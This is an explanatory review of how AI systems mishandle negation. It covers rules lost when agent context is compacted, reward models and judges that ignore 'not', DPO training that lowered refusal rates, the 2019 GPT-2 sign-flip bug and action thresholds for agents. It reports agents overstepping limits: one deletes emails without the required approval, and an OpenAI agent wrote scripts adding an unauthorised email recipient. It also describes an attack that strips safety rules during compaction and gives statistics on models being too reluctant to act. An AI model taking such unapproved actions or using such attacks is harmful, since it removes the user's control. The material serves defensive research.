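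The audit does show that wording affects these models' verdicts. Every model's index was higher than chance variation would produce, and removing the randomness from the models' choice of words did not lower it. Pairs of models gave the same verdict 73% of the time on the affirmative proposals and 59% on their simple negations. But every negated prompt contained the "not", so no prohibition was lost. Many of the apparent endorsements came from models that opposed the act and chose a misleading answer. Some of the rest may be misreadings. None is disobedience, because the models were asked to judge opinions rather than follow orders. Elkins and Chun say they did not test whether models obey prohibitions.

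### Rules that disappear from an agent's context

When an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, loses a prohibition, the loss can lead directly to a prohibited action. An agent's context is the text it receives at each step, including the user's instructions and a record of its work so far. Because the context has a maximum length, the software running a long task periodically replaces the record with a summary, which is called compaction. If the summary omits a rule, the agent can no longer see that rule unless a copy is kept elsewhere.

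*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that needs the user's approval before deleting emails. When its context is compacted, the summary omits this condition and describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. The user tells the agent to continue, and it deletes ten emails without asking. The agent did not disobey the prohibition, because the prohibition was no longer in its context. The user may not notice the problem until the emails are gone, since the agent is still working on the right task.

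The same study tested constraints that users had given coding agents during real work, and at most 28.6% survived compaction. The figure covers several kinds of constraint and does not show whether prohibitions fared worse than other rules. They may have, because a summary mostly records what an agent has done and what remains to be done, and obeying "don't delete anything" leaves no action to record.

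Repeated summaries lose more rules, though at a slowing rate. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes tests in which agents started with three rules and, on average, had lost about one after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. If every compaction had removed a third of the remaining rules, as the first did, only 3 × (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.05, would have been left after ten. A rule that gets into the first summary is evidently much more likely to get into the next.

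These were leading models, so the problem isn't limited to weak ones. Standard tests of agents can easily miss it, because the information that survived was mainly what the agent could reread in files. A coding agent that loses track of its work can reopen the code, finish the job and earn full marks on a test that checks only the code. But a rule that the user typed into the conversation may not be in any file.

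One remedy is to store the rules separately and add them back after each compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, a program extracted the constraints and kept them apart from the summary. It preserved over 90% of them, and the agents then complied in 93% to 96% of cases. These results can't be compared directly with the 28.6%, because they come from three controlled scenarios in which the researchers had inserted the constraints themselves.

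*Governance Decay* (2026) proposes a similar method under the name "constraint pinning". It also describes an attack in which an outsider manipulates the compaction so that the summary leaves out a legitimate safety rule. The agent then no longer has the rule, so the attacker does not need to persuade the agent to break it.

A program that stored the rules separately would need to keep list items with their heading. Suppose a project's instructions list "delete branches" and "email customers" under the heading "Never do the following". If the program saved the two items without the heading, it would repeat the seizure error and give the agent the reversed rules after every compaction.

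### Lost, misread or disobeyed

Agents can also break rules that are still in their context. Gamage (2026), cited in *Governance Decay*, found that agents follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation grows, and attributes this to the model's attention being spread over more text. If so, the prohibition is ignored, and keeping it in the context would not be enough to prevent the error.

The damage looks the same in each case, so an investigator has to examine the context at the moment the agent acted and, where it is available, the agent's written reasoning. For the ten deleted emails, the possibilities would be:

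| Is the approval rule in the context? | The agent's reasoning | Diagnosis | Polarity flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Treats deletion as part of the task | Lost | Yes |
| Yes | Takes the rule to allow deletion | Misread | Yes |
| Yes | States the rule correctly, then decides to delete anyway | Understood and disobeyed | No |
| Yes | Does not mention the rule | Unclear | Unclear |

The last row may be common. *Governance Decay* also cites Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), who found that coding agents break more structural rules as the number of requirements grows. An agent that breaks a rule may have overlooked it or sacrificed it to meet another requirement. The agent's written reasoning doesn't always show which, because a model can leave out what influenced it.

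Some failures after a loss of context involve no prohibition. The main example in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) is an incident that OpenAI recorded on 17 October 2026. After a context reset, one of OpenAI's agents turned to an unrelated, malicious task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an outgoing email. It never ran them. The agent had lost its assignment, so this was not a polarity flip. Zava recommends that the software reload both the task and the agent's permissions after any reset or compaction, before the agent can use a tool again.

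## Reward models and training signals that point the wrong way

A prohibition dropped from an agent's context can lead to one wrong action, but a fault in a training signal can affect every answer the model gives afterwards. The fault can take three forms. A scorer may ignore a negation in the text it scores. A training rule may let a model move towards the opposite of the answer it was meant to learn. Or a programmer may misplace a minus sign, so that training favours the answers that an accurate score rates low.

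### Scores for generated images

Developers of image generators use automatic scores to check whether a picture matches its prompt, to train generators, and to pick the best of several pictures. *NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these scores on prompts such as "a non-red cup". CLIPScore, BLIPScore and NegationCLIP compare an embedding of the prompt with one of the picture. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are reward models that predict which picture a person would prefer.

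The benchmark, published in October 2026, has 4,800 prompts, each with up to two positive and two negated statements. Every named object must appear, so a picture of an empty park doesn't pass as "a non-wooden bench". It also avoids statements that a picture would satisfy by luck, such as "a cup that is not flying".

Three people labelled each of 600 generated pictures, and a picture's human score was the share of its required objects and statements that were correct. The researchers compared these scores with the automatic ones using Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, this is:

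τ = 100 × (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of picture pairs that both scores rank in the same order, and D is the number they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 100 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relationship and −100 means a reversed ranking.

The six scores had a τ between 20.5 and 49.1 on prompts with one positive statement, and between −22.2 and 20.7 on prompts with one negated statement. PickScore's τ fell from 49.1 to −1.9, and that of NegationCLIP, which was trained on negated captions, fell from 29.4 to 2.9. The annotators agreed with one another at 88.1 on these prompts, so the labels do not explain the drop.

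A score can have a τ near zero without being random. For "a non-red cup", a score that ignores "non-" would correctly favour pictures with a cup over pictures without one, but wrongly favour red cups over blue ones, and these two effects could cancel out. Each τ is also computed from only 90 pictures and has a confidence interval about 32 points wide, so BLIPScore's −22.2 is probably the only one truly below zero. The 90 pictures also came from many different prompts, whereas training a generator requires correctly ranking pictures made from the same prompt.

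A developer who tests only prompts that mix positive and negated statements may miss the problem, because the positive part can produce the agreement, as in image search. When prompts contained only two negated statements, τ was between −0.6 and 17.1. Adding one positive statement raised it to between 17.6 and 34.6, although the prompts still had two negations.

A generator trained on a score with a τ near zero learns nothing about what to leave out. If τ is negative, the training signal has the wrong sign, and the generator learns to include what the prompt forbids.

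Nine of the eleven image generators that Elfatairy and colleagues tested did worse with one negated statement than with one positive one. For colours, average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3%. Across all prompts, 41.5% of the failed statements failed because the picture showed what the prompt had ruled out. The researchers did not trace this to the scores used in training, and captions that rarely mention absent things could produce the same result.

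### Judges that give the same answer to opposite questions

A vision-language model can instead serve as a judge by answering questions about a picture. Elfatairy and colleagues asked eight such judges about each negated statement in two ways, such as "Is the bench wooden?" and "Is the bench non-wooden?" A judge that takes the "non-" into account should reverse its answer every time. One that ignores it will never reverse its answer, and one that answers at random will do so half the time.

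The table shows six of the eight judges. Agreement with the human verdict on the whole picture is given as Cohen's κ, where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. The last column shows the share of pictures each judge passed under each wording. People passed 34.3% of the pictures.

| Judge | Answers reversed | Agreement, affirmative wording | Agreement, negated wording | Pictures passed, affirmative → negated |
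|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 80.0% | 49.9 | 48.6 | 32.7% → 35.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.5% | 74.3 | 66.5 | 33.5% → 36.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.1% | 69.7 | 54.1 | 32.8% → 44.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.9% | 69.0 | 50.2 | 36.2% → 41.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 51.1% | 69.5 | 52.6 | 33.3% → 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.7% | 52.8 | 44.3 | 24.5% → 14.7% |

Of the two families, only Qwen3-VL improved with size, with the larger model reversing its answer more often than the smaller one. The larger InternVL3.5 did so less often than its smaller version, and barely more often than chance.

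The flip test measures consistency, so a judge can score well on it and still be wrong. VQAScore reversed its answers most often, but with the affirmative wording it judged only 61.3% of individual negated statements correctly, compared with 80.4% for Qwen3-VL-32B.

The judges also erred in opposite directions. Under the negated wording, Qwen3-VL-8B passed ten percentage points more pictures than people did. Qwen2.5-VL-7B passed less than half as many as people did, because it answered "no" to most questions, however they were worded. Used as a reward, Qwen3-VL-8B would reward a generator for some wooden benches, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B would penalize it for benches correctly made of metal.

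The researchers also compared the probabilities behind the answers. If a judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for "Is the bench wooden?", it should give "yes" a probability of 0.1 for "Is the bench non-wooden?", so that the two add up to 1. The sum differed from 1 by an average of 0.589 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.225 for Qwen3-VL-32B. This measure can reveal a problem even when the final answer flips as it should.

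### Letting a program apply the "not"

Elfatairy and colleagues' own scorer never receives the word "not". Each prompt comes with a list of typed requirements, for example that a bench must be present and that the property "wooden" must be false. One model checks for the bench, and another compares its appearance with the words "wooden", "metal", "plastic" and "glass". Because the "wooden" requirement is negated, an ordinary program then fails the picture if "wooden" is the closest match.

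This scorer reached a κ of 72.0 with 1.24 billion parameters. Only Qwen3-VL-32B did better, at 74.3, and only with the affirmative wording. The comparison slightly favours the scorer, because the researchers tuned its thresholds on 140 of the 600 labelled pictures.

Much of the benefit doesn't require the special detectors. All eight judges agreed with people better when they were asked "Is the bench wooden?" and a program treated "no" as the right answer than when the question was worded negatively, with gains of 1.3 to 18.8 points. Asking one question about the whole prompt, the simplest way to turn a judge into a reward, gave a κ of at most 48.4. A developer can therefore keep an existing judge, split the prompt into affirmative questions and reverse the answers in code.

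One weakness of the method is that failing to find something doesn't prove it is absent. Of the negated relations that passed, such as "not in front of", 19.0% passed only because the program could not establish any relation between the objects. For depth, the figure was 55.5%. Some of these passes were correct, since two objects can be equally far away, but others may reflect poor measurement.

The list of requirements must also be correct. The benchmark's prompts come from templates, so its list is always accurate. For a real user's request, another model would have to write the list, and it could drop the "not" before any checking began.

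### Reward models for text

Published tests of this kind are scarce for reward models that score text. Most robustness tests do the reverse, changing the wording of a reply while keeping its meaning. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, for example, altered features such as formatting, length and tone in the better of two replies, and checked whether the reward model still preferred it. Such models usually learn by minimising:

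loss = −ln σ(R(better reply) − R(worse reply))

R is the model's score, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The loss rewards any feature that separates the better replies from the worse ones in the training data, even if the feature is irrelevant. Liu and colleagues gave less weight to pairs whose ranking depended on irrelevant features. On the hard part of a standard test, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0%.

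Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, likewise found that reward models rely too much on length and on whether a reply complies with the request. Neither study tested negation, but both give reason to worry about it. "You should take this with alcohol" and "You should not take this with alcohol" have almost the same length, format and tone. A reward model that depends on those features will give them almost the same score.

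A suitable test would pair two questions with two replies, as Weller and colleagues' search benchmark pairs queries with passages. To pass, the reward model would have to score a walnut cake higher than a lemon cake when the user asks for a dish with nuts, and lower when the user asks for a dish without them.

### Graders and criteria with negative points

Developers increasingly train models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria, each worth a set number of points. A language model checks each criterion, and a program adds up the points. Some criteria describe faults and carry negative points. A rubric for a question about chest pain might deduct five points if the reply "fails to advise calling an ambulance".

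A rubric may deduct five points when a reply fails to advise calling an ambulance. If the reply does advise it, the grader should answer "not met". But a grader that judges whether the reply is good, instead of whether it meets the criterion, may answer "met". The good reply then loses five points, while a reply that never mentions an ambulance loses none. Elkins and Chun's audit of moral judgements had a similar problem, because a formula turned "disagree" into support for an act that the model opposed.

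Researchers seem to expect this mistake, judging by the instructions they write for graders. The prompt in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) warns that a good response "should be classified as false" on criteria with negative points. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, explains the same rule several times. A prompt in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) tells a model that rewrites criteria to think only about which replies should trigger the penalty, even if the criterion begins with "fails to" or "does not".

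*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) goes further and uses a separate prompt for faults. The grader says whether the fault is present, and the program records 0 if it is and 1 if it isn't. Code therefore does the reversal, as in the image benchmark. But a fault can itself be an omission, so the grader may still have to work out whether something is missing.

It is unclear how often graders get negative criteria wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples of graders' errors, including one where Claude Opus 4.7 marked a satisfied criterion as violated, but it sorts them by subject, such as format or logic, not by whether the criterion was negative.

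An average error rate would not settle how much harm these mistakes do. If a grader gives the wrong verdict on a criterion with probability e, whether or not the criterion is met, then on average:

measured difference between two replies = (1 − 2e) × true difference

When the error rate e is 10%, training still receives 80% of the true difference, in the right direction. This is one reason training can tolerate erroneous rewards, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* concludes. But suppose a tenth of the criteria are negative, and the grader gets these wrong 90% of the time and the others only 1% of the time. The average error rate is still about 10%, but 1 − 2e is −0.8 for the negative criteria, so training steadily teaches the model to commit the listed faults.

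### A preference for "No" that produces "Yes"

Training can also go wrong when every label is right. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and trains a language model directly on pairs of replies. For each pair it minimises:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p⁺ / p⁻) − ln(p⁺ref / p⁻ref)])

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and the rejected reply. The two "ref" values are the corresponding probabilities from a fixed reference copy, usually the model before training, and β is a positive constant.

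The loss depends on the two probabilities only through their ratio. Suppose a model starts with 80% on "No" and 10% on "Never", and training teaches it to prefer "No". If it ends with 1% on "No" and 0.01% on "Never", the ratio has risen from 8 to 100 and, with β = 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.57. By this measure the training has succeeded, but almost 99% of the probability is now on other words, and the loss doesn't prevent "Yes" from being one of them.

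Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that this happens in practice. They gave small models a statement and asked them to say in one word whether they agreed. After some ordinary training on the preferred word, they applied DPO to a single question. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, each with a different question.

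| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Words of different meaning that rose most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
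| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The preferred word lost probability in every case, an effect Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement. The loss was harmless when the preferred and rejected words had opposite meanings, because the probability went to variants of the preferred word, such as "yes" without a capital. But when the two words had similar meanings, much of the probability could go to a word with the opposite meaning.

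### Why similar answers cause the reversal

A language model computes a list of numbers, h, from the prompt and has a fixed-length vector for every word it can output. A word's logit is the dot product of its vector and h. To make "No" more likely relative to "Never", training moves h in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. This also raises the logit of every other word whose vector points in that direction.

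An invented example with two numbers per word shows how this can favour "Yes". The first number runs from negative to positive answers, and the second stands for emphasis. "Never" is both more negative and more emphatic than "No". The difference, "No" minus "Never", is (1, −1), so it points towards positive answers. Suppose that h starts at (−1, −2) and training adds twice this difference, which takes it to (1, −4):

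| Word | Vector | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | (1, 0) | 9% | 88% |
| "No" | (−1, 0) | 67% | 12% |
| "Never" | (−2, 1) | 24% | 0.1% |

Training raised the probability of "No" from 2.7 times that of "Never" to 148 times, as the loss is designed to do. But training the model away from "Never", the most negative answer, also made it less negative, and "Yes" became more probable than either.

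In practice, training also changes the word vectors, which favours the preferred word. Razin and colleagues prove that if training changed only those vectors and kept h fixed, the preferred word's probability could never fall.

For longer replies, they derive a score that predicts how much displacement a pair will cause:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

H⁺ is the sum of the model's internal vectors across the preferred reply, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one. The score is high when the model represents the two replies similarly. When the researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs, the groups with higher scores caused more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict displacement.

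That result matters for anyone teaching a model negation with pairs of replies that differ only in a "not". Such replies are nearly identical as text, but the score depends on how the model represents them, so a developer would have to compute the score for each pair to know whether the training was likely to backfire.

### Training that made models refuse less

Razin and colleagues found the same effect when they trained two chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Each chatbot wrote two replies to every request, and the researchers marked refusals as better than compliance. But for over 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals, like the pair "No" and "Never", so the researchers used a reward model to pick the better one.

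After DPO, the share of requests refused fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These rates are for the training requests, and the rates on new requests fell by similar amounts. Training had no other objective, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drop.

Removing pairs that were too similar fixed the problem. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more lowered refusal rates again. Because this filtering discards at least 85% of the data, it may be better to collect pairs that differ clearly in the first place. Training on human-labelled replies from a varied set of other models did not lower refusal rates.

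Another fix adds a second term to the loss, −λ × ln p⁺, where λ is a positive constant. This term rises whenever the preferred reply becomes less probable, so the loss no longer depends only on the ratio. Adding it prevented the drop in refusals but increased refusals less than filtering did. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show how severe the effect is in today's leading models.

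### The reversed sign at OpenAI

In 2019 a single bug reversed an entire training run. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone, among other tasks. People chose the best of four continuations, a reward model learned from their choices, and GPT-2 then learned to produce text with a high total reward:

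R = r − β × ln(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the model in training gives the text, and ρ is the probability the original model gives it. The second part penalizes the model for drifting away from natural language. Without it, the model could produce nonsense that happened to score well.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. By their account, a reversed reward normally leads to incoherent output. This bug reversed the penalty as well, so the model wrote fluent text with the worst possible score. The team had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening was.

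A small example shows how reversing the penalty kept the text fluent. Suppose that β is 0.5 and the original model chooses among three continuations: a pleasant one with a probability of 0.99 and a score of 2, an explicit one with a probability of 0.01 and a score of −3, and a string of gibberish with a probability of one in a billion and a score of −3. The table shows the total reward for a model that always produces the same continuation, under each combination of signs.

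| Quantity that training maximises | Pleasant | Explicit | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| r − penalty (intended) | **2.0** | −5.3 | −13.4 |
| −r + penalty | −2.0 | 5.3 | **13.4** |
| −r − penalty | −2.0 | **0.7** | −7.4 |
| r + penalty | 2.0 | −0.7 | **7.4** |

A minus sign in front of the whole formula gives the second row, where the model is rewarded most for drifting as far as possible from natural language. This is consistent with the team's statement that a flipped reward usually produces incoherent text. If the bug also reversed the penalty a second time, the two reversals cancelled out, which gives the third row. The score was still reversed, but the penalty again restrained the model. Ziegler and colleagues do not print the faulty code, so this explanation is inferred from the model's fluent output.

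The parts of the run that worked made the outcome worse. The penalty kept the text readable, and the more accurately the reward model had learned what people disliked, the better it guided GPT-2 towards producing it. Gibberish would have been a much safer failure, because anyone who looked at it would have known that the run was broken, and it could not have harmed anyone.

The incident also shows that a reversed signal is a different problem from a noisy one. Training can average out a great deal of disagreement among people, but more data does not correct a reversed sign. On the positive-tone task, the hired labellers picked the same continuation as the researchers only 38% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Even so, in runs with the correct sign, labellers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time.

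The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only once it had finished. In both the paper and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), they suggest copying the cord in Toyota's factories that lets any worker stop the production line. With a similar mechanism, any labeller who saw a stream of explicit text could have halted the run.

### Checking the direction before training

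A stop button limits the damage, but a short test could have prevented it. Ziegler and colleagues don't describe such a test, but their objective suggests one. A developer could write a pleasant, an explicit and a gibberish continuation by hand, run them through the complete program and compare the total rewards that training would receive. The pleasant text should score higher than the explicit text, which should score higher than the gibberish. In the example above, each wrong combination of signs fails at least one of these comparisons. The 2019 bug fails only the first, so a test for fluency alone would have missed it.

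The test must use the final number, because a later line of code can reverse the score even when the reward model ranks the three texts correctly. The developer should also decide the expected order by reading the texts, because a test that copies its definition of "higher is better" from the faulty code will pass despite the error.

A short practice run can catch errors that occur only during training. Before using human ratings, Ziegler and colleagues tested their method on a smaller model with a known reward, the output of a program that classified reviews as positive or negative. They used this set-up to study how many ratings the method needed, but it can also check the direction of training. The text should become more positive within a short run, and if it becomes more negative, a sign is wrong somewhere.

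These tests would not detect likelihood displacement, which can happen even when the sign in DPO is correct. A developer can look for it by tracking the probability of the preferred reply during a short run, as well as its lead over the rejected one. Tracking some replies outside the training pair also helps, such as "Yes" when the pair is "No" and "Never", or compliance when both replies are refusals.

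They would also miss a scorer that ignores negation if all the test prompts are affirmative. Every check of direction therefore needs a negated version in which the expected order is reversed, and a rubric needs at least one good and one bad reply for each criterion with negative points.

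## How an agent should act when polarity is uncertain

Suppose a voice-controlled agent receives the command "Delete the backups". Its speech recogniser sometimes drops a negation, so the user may have said "Don't delete the backups". The agent can delete the backups, keep them or ask. The best choice depends on how likely each mistake is and how much damage it would do.

Let p be the probability that the user forbade the action. Let A be the cost of doing something the user forbade, and B the cost of failing to do something the user wanted. On average:

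cost of acting = p × A

cost of refraining = (1 − p) × B

Acting is better than refraining when pA is smaller than (1 − p)B, which is the same as:

p < B / (A + B)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the agent should follow the more probable reading. If taking a forbidden action would do 99 times as much damage as omitting a requested one, the agent should refrain whenever the probability that the action was forbidden exceeds 1%.

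Asking also has drawbacks, such as taking the user's time and causing delay. If the reply resolves the uncertainty, the agent avoids both mistakes, so asking is best when the loss from these drawbacks is less than both pA and (1 − p)B.

### The probability that a "not" is missing

Two kinds of command produce a transcript without a "not": ordinary commands, and prohibitions that lost their negation. Bayes' theorem gives the share of the second kind:

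p = fL / (fL + 1 − f)

Here f is the share of commands that are prohibitions, and L is the share of negations the recogniser loses. If f is 10% and L is 3%, p is 0.003/0.903, or about 0.33%.

Suppose the backups are the only copy of important files, so A is 1,000, and keeping them only wastes storage, so B is 1. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Since p is more than three times that, the agent should not delete the backups, even though the user almost certainly asked it to. The expected loss is 3.3 from deleting the backups and about 1 from keeping them, so the agent should ask the user if the loss from asking is less than about 1.

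These inputs are invented, and small changes to them can reverse the decision. If the recogniser loses fewer than 0.9% of negations, the agent should go ahead. But people may mention deleting backups mainly to warn against it. If half of all such commands are prohibitions, p rises to 2.9%. A developer therefore needs a separate estimate for each risky action of how often users forbid it.

The agent may also be able to make the mistake less harmful. If it moves the backups to a folder that empties after 30 days, A might fall to 10 and the threshold would rise to 9%. The agent could then proceed at once and tell the user what it had done.

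### When doing nothing is the greater risk

"When in doubt, do nothing" works for the backups because A is so much larger than B. Now suppose a building's control system receives the command "Close the gas valve" during a leak. Closing the valve by mistake would interrupt the heating for an hour (A = 1), while leaving it open could cause an explosion (B = 1,000). The threshold is 99.9%, so the system should close the valve immediately. Even a short delay to ask could do more harm than the mistakes it prevents.

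Recognisers also add negations. If they do this to 1% of affirmative commands, the earlier figures hardly change. When the transcript reads "Don't close the gas valve", p is then 0.097/0.106, or 91.5%, which is still below the threshold.

| Transcript | p | A | B | Cost of acting | Cost of refraining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delete the backups" | 0.33% | 1,000 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.0 | Refrain |
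| "Delete the backups" (recoverable for 30 days) | 0.33% | 10 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.0 | Act |
| "Close the gas valve" | 0.33% | 1 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 997 | Act |
| "Don't close the gas valve" | 91.5% | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 85 | Act |
| "Don't close the gas valve" (it also feeds a hospital generator) | 91.5% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 915 | 85 | Refrain |

In the fourth row, the system would close the valve despite the "don't", which is a good reason to check the costs. A is the cost of closing the valve when someone has forbidden it, and people usually forbid things for a reason. The caller may know about the generator in the last row when the system doesn't. An agent that relies on the average cost of an action will therefore tend to underestimate A.

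### Which checks add information

Before deciding, the agent can look for more evidence. The effect of a check is easiest to see in odds, p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × P(result if forbidden) / P(result if wanted)

The odds that the user forbade deleting the backups are 1 to 300, and the agent needs them to be below 1 to 1,000 before deleting them.

Rereading the transcript does not change the odds that the user said "not". A second reading will find no "not" whether or not the user said it, so the probability of that result is 1 in both cases. A vote among five language models would not change the odds either, because all five would read the same transcript. The quotation check on clinical notes could not restore lost negations for the same reason.

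Running a different recogniser on the same recording can help only if it makes different mistakes. If the two recognisers' errors were independent, the second would miss only 3% of the negations that the first had lost. A second transcript without a "not" would then lower the odds that the speaker said one to 1 in 10,000, and the agent could act. But the same noise affects both programs. If the second recogniser misses 60% of the negations that the first lost, the odds fall only to 1 in 500. The second recogniser would have to recover more than 70% of those negations to justify acting. A developer can't calculate this share from the programs' separate error rates, and so has to run both on the same recordings and compare their mistakes.

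A recording from a second microphone closer to the speaker is better evidence, because it picks up less of the noise. A restatement by the speaker is also better evidence.

Ignored negations need different checks from lost ones. If the transcript reads "Don't delete the backups" and the agent still plans to delete them, the negation is in the text, so a second reading, or another model, may catch the error. Asking the user to repeat the command might only give the agent the same sentence to misread again.

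### Asking the speaker to repeat a few words

In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) built a program that chooses which words to ask about while a person is still speaking. For each transcribed word, it estimates the probability that a clearer repetition would correct that word or restore words missing just before it. A missing word can leave traces in the gap, such as speech sounds or some probability that the recogniser gave to a word it didn't output. The researchers trained the program on conversations recorded by both a distant microphone and one close to each speaker, so that it could learn where the two transcripts differed.

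The program asks for the words between two points in the transcript. In "I see a rash", it might flag "see" and the gap before it, then ask what the patient said between "I" and "a rash". A language model inserts the reply and can change only the flagged words.

The recogniser had a WER of 30.0% on recordings of meetings. Repetition removed 23% of the word errors when a speech synthesiser supplied the replies, and 16% when the replies came from the close microphone. On recordings of dinner parties, where the WER was 64%, repetition removed 18% and 13% respectively.

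Methods that used no new audio did much worse. A language model that received the recogniser's five best guesses removed only 6% of the errors in the meetings. Filtering the noise out of the recording raised the WER to 32.4%. The recording contained some unused information, since always picking the best of the five guesses would have removed 28% of the errors, but the language model failed to identify which guess was best.

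The repetitions would be very tiresome. Parashar and colleagues count each interruption as 1 and each repeated word as 0.05, and the 23% reduction required a total of 6 per minute of speech. If the speaker repeats up to six words each time, that is about five interruptions a minute. An agent could ask far less often, because most misheard words don't affect a high-stakes action. The program counts every wrong word equally, as WER does. Weighting each error by its expected harm would make it ask about "not" but ignore "um".

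Some of the program's requests were false alarms. In one case, the recogniser had correctly transcribed "All these changes are not really", but the program asked for those words again. In the meetings, when the program was set so that 70% of the word fragments it flagged were wrong, it found 32.5% of the wrong fragments. With a looser setting, at which half of the flagged fragments were wrong, it found 61.7%.

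The procedure also introduced errors. One speaker's "there something like that" was transcribed correctly at first but became "There's something like that" after the repetition. In other cases, the recogniser misheard the reply, or the language model left out part of a correct one. The reductions in WER already account for these errors but don't show how many negations the procedure restored or lost.

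If the reply is empty, the program deletes the words it asked about. This would be dangerous in an agent, because the check itself could remove a speaker's "don't" if the speaker failed to answer. An agent should therefore not treat silence as an answer.

The replies were also simulated, and a real speaker might paraphrase or answer only part of the question. If a reply is wrong with probability r, and the agent follows it, the average cost of asking becomes:

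cost of question + r × [pA + (1 − p)B]

For the backups, an r of 2% adds only 0.09, so asking is still best if the penalty for asking is below 0.91. At 23%, asking is no better than leaving the backups alone, even with no penalty.

### Whether models act at the right threshold

A program can calculate the threshold for an action, but developers often let the language model decide. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested how well 44 open models make such decisions. One question was whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. A rule gave each action a score for how much closer it would bring things to normal:

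benefit = |v| − |v + t|

The room's state is v, where 0 is normal, and the tool changes it by t. The benefit is how much closer the tool brings the room to normal. A humidifier that adds 2 has a benefit of 2 in a very dry room at −2, but a benefit of −2 in a dangerously wet room at 3. The right answer is "Yes" when the benefit is above zero.

The researchers measured two things separately: how well a model distinguishes helpful actions from the rest (its sensitivity), and the benefit at which it becomes more likely to answer "Yes" than "No" (its criterion). Accuracy alone doesn't separate them. On another test, about when to call a software tool, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

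With reasoning turned off, 18 of the 21 models whose criterion could be estimated well were too reluctant to act, answering "Yes" less often than the rule warranted. The median model approved 43% of the actions with the smallest benefit and 46% of those with the largest, compared with 13% to 17% of the harmful ones. So the models responded to whether an action would help, but hardly at all to how much. This suggests that models may apply the decision rule poorly, since it depends on the size of the costs, although the test did not vary the cost of a wrong answer.

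The criterion can also change from one release to the next. Two versions of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so replacing a model with its successor may turn a hesitant agent into a rash one. Reasoning before answering moved the criterion of several models towards zero. In Qwen3.5 27B, it fell from 2.67 to 1.57.

Some of the reluctance was only a preference for the word "No". Dong and colleagues gave 16 models reversed versions of the same questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. A cautious model should answer "Yes" to the reversed questions more often. Four models, three from the Qwen3.5 family and GLM-4-32B, mostly answered "No" to both versions. They said "Yes" to 15% to 20% of the original questions and to 9% to 26% of the reversed ones, apart from one exception of 43%. The other twelve were still cautious after the researchers corrected for any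 preference for either word.

An agent built on one of those four models might refrain from an action if prompted with "Is this wise?" but take it if prompted with "Is this a mistake?" Its software could use both prompts and consult the user if the answers conflict.

Dong and colleagues could shift a model's criterion by adding fixed numbers to its internal activations. But pushing five models towards acting lowered their balanced accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations of model and test. When the researchers instead used 50 labelled examples from each test to choose the direction and strength of the shift, only one combination got worse. Whether a model is too cautious or too rash may depend on the task.

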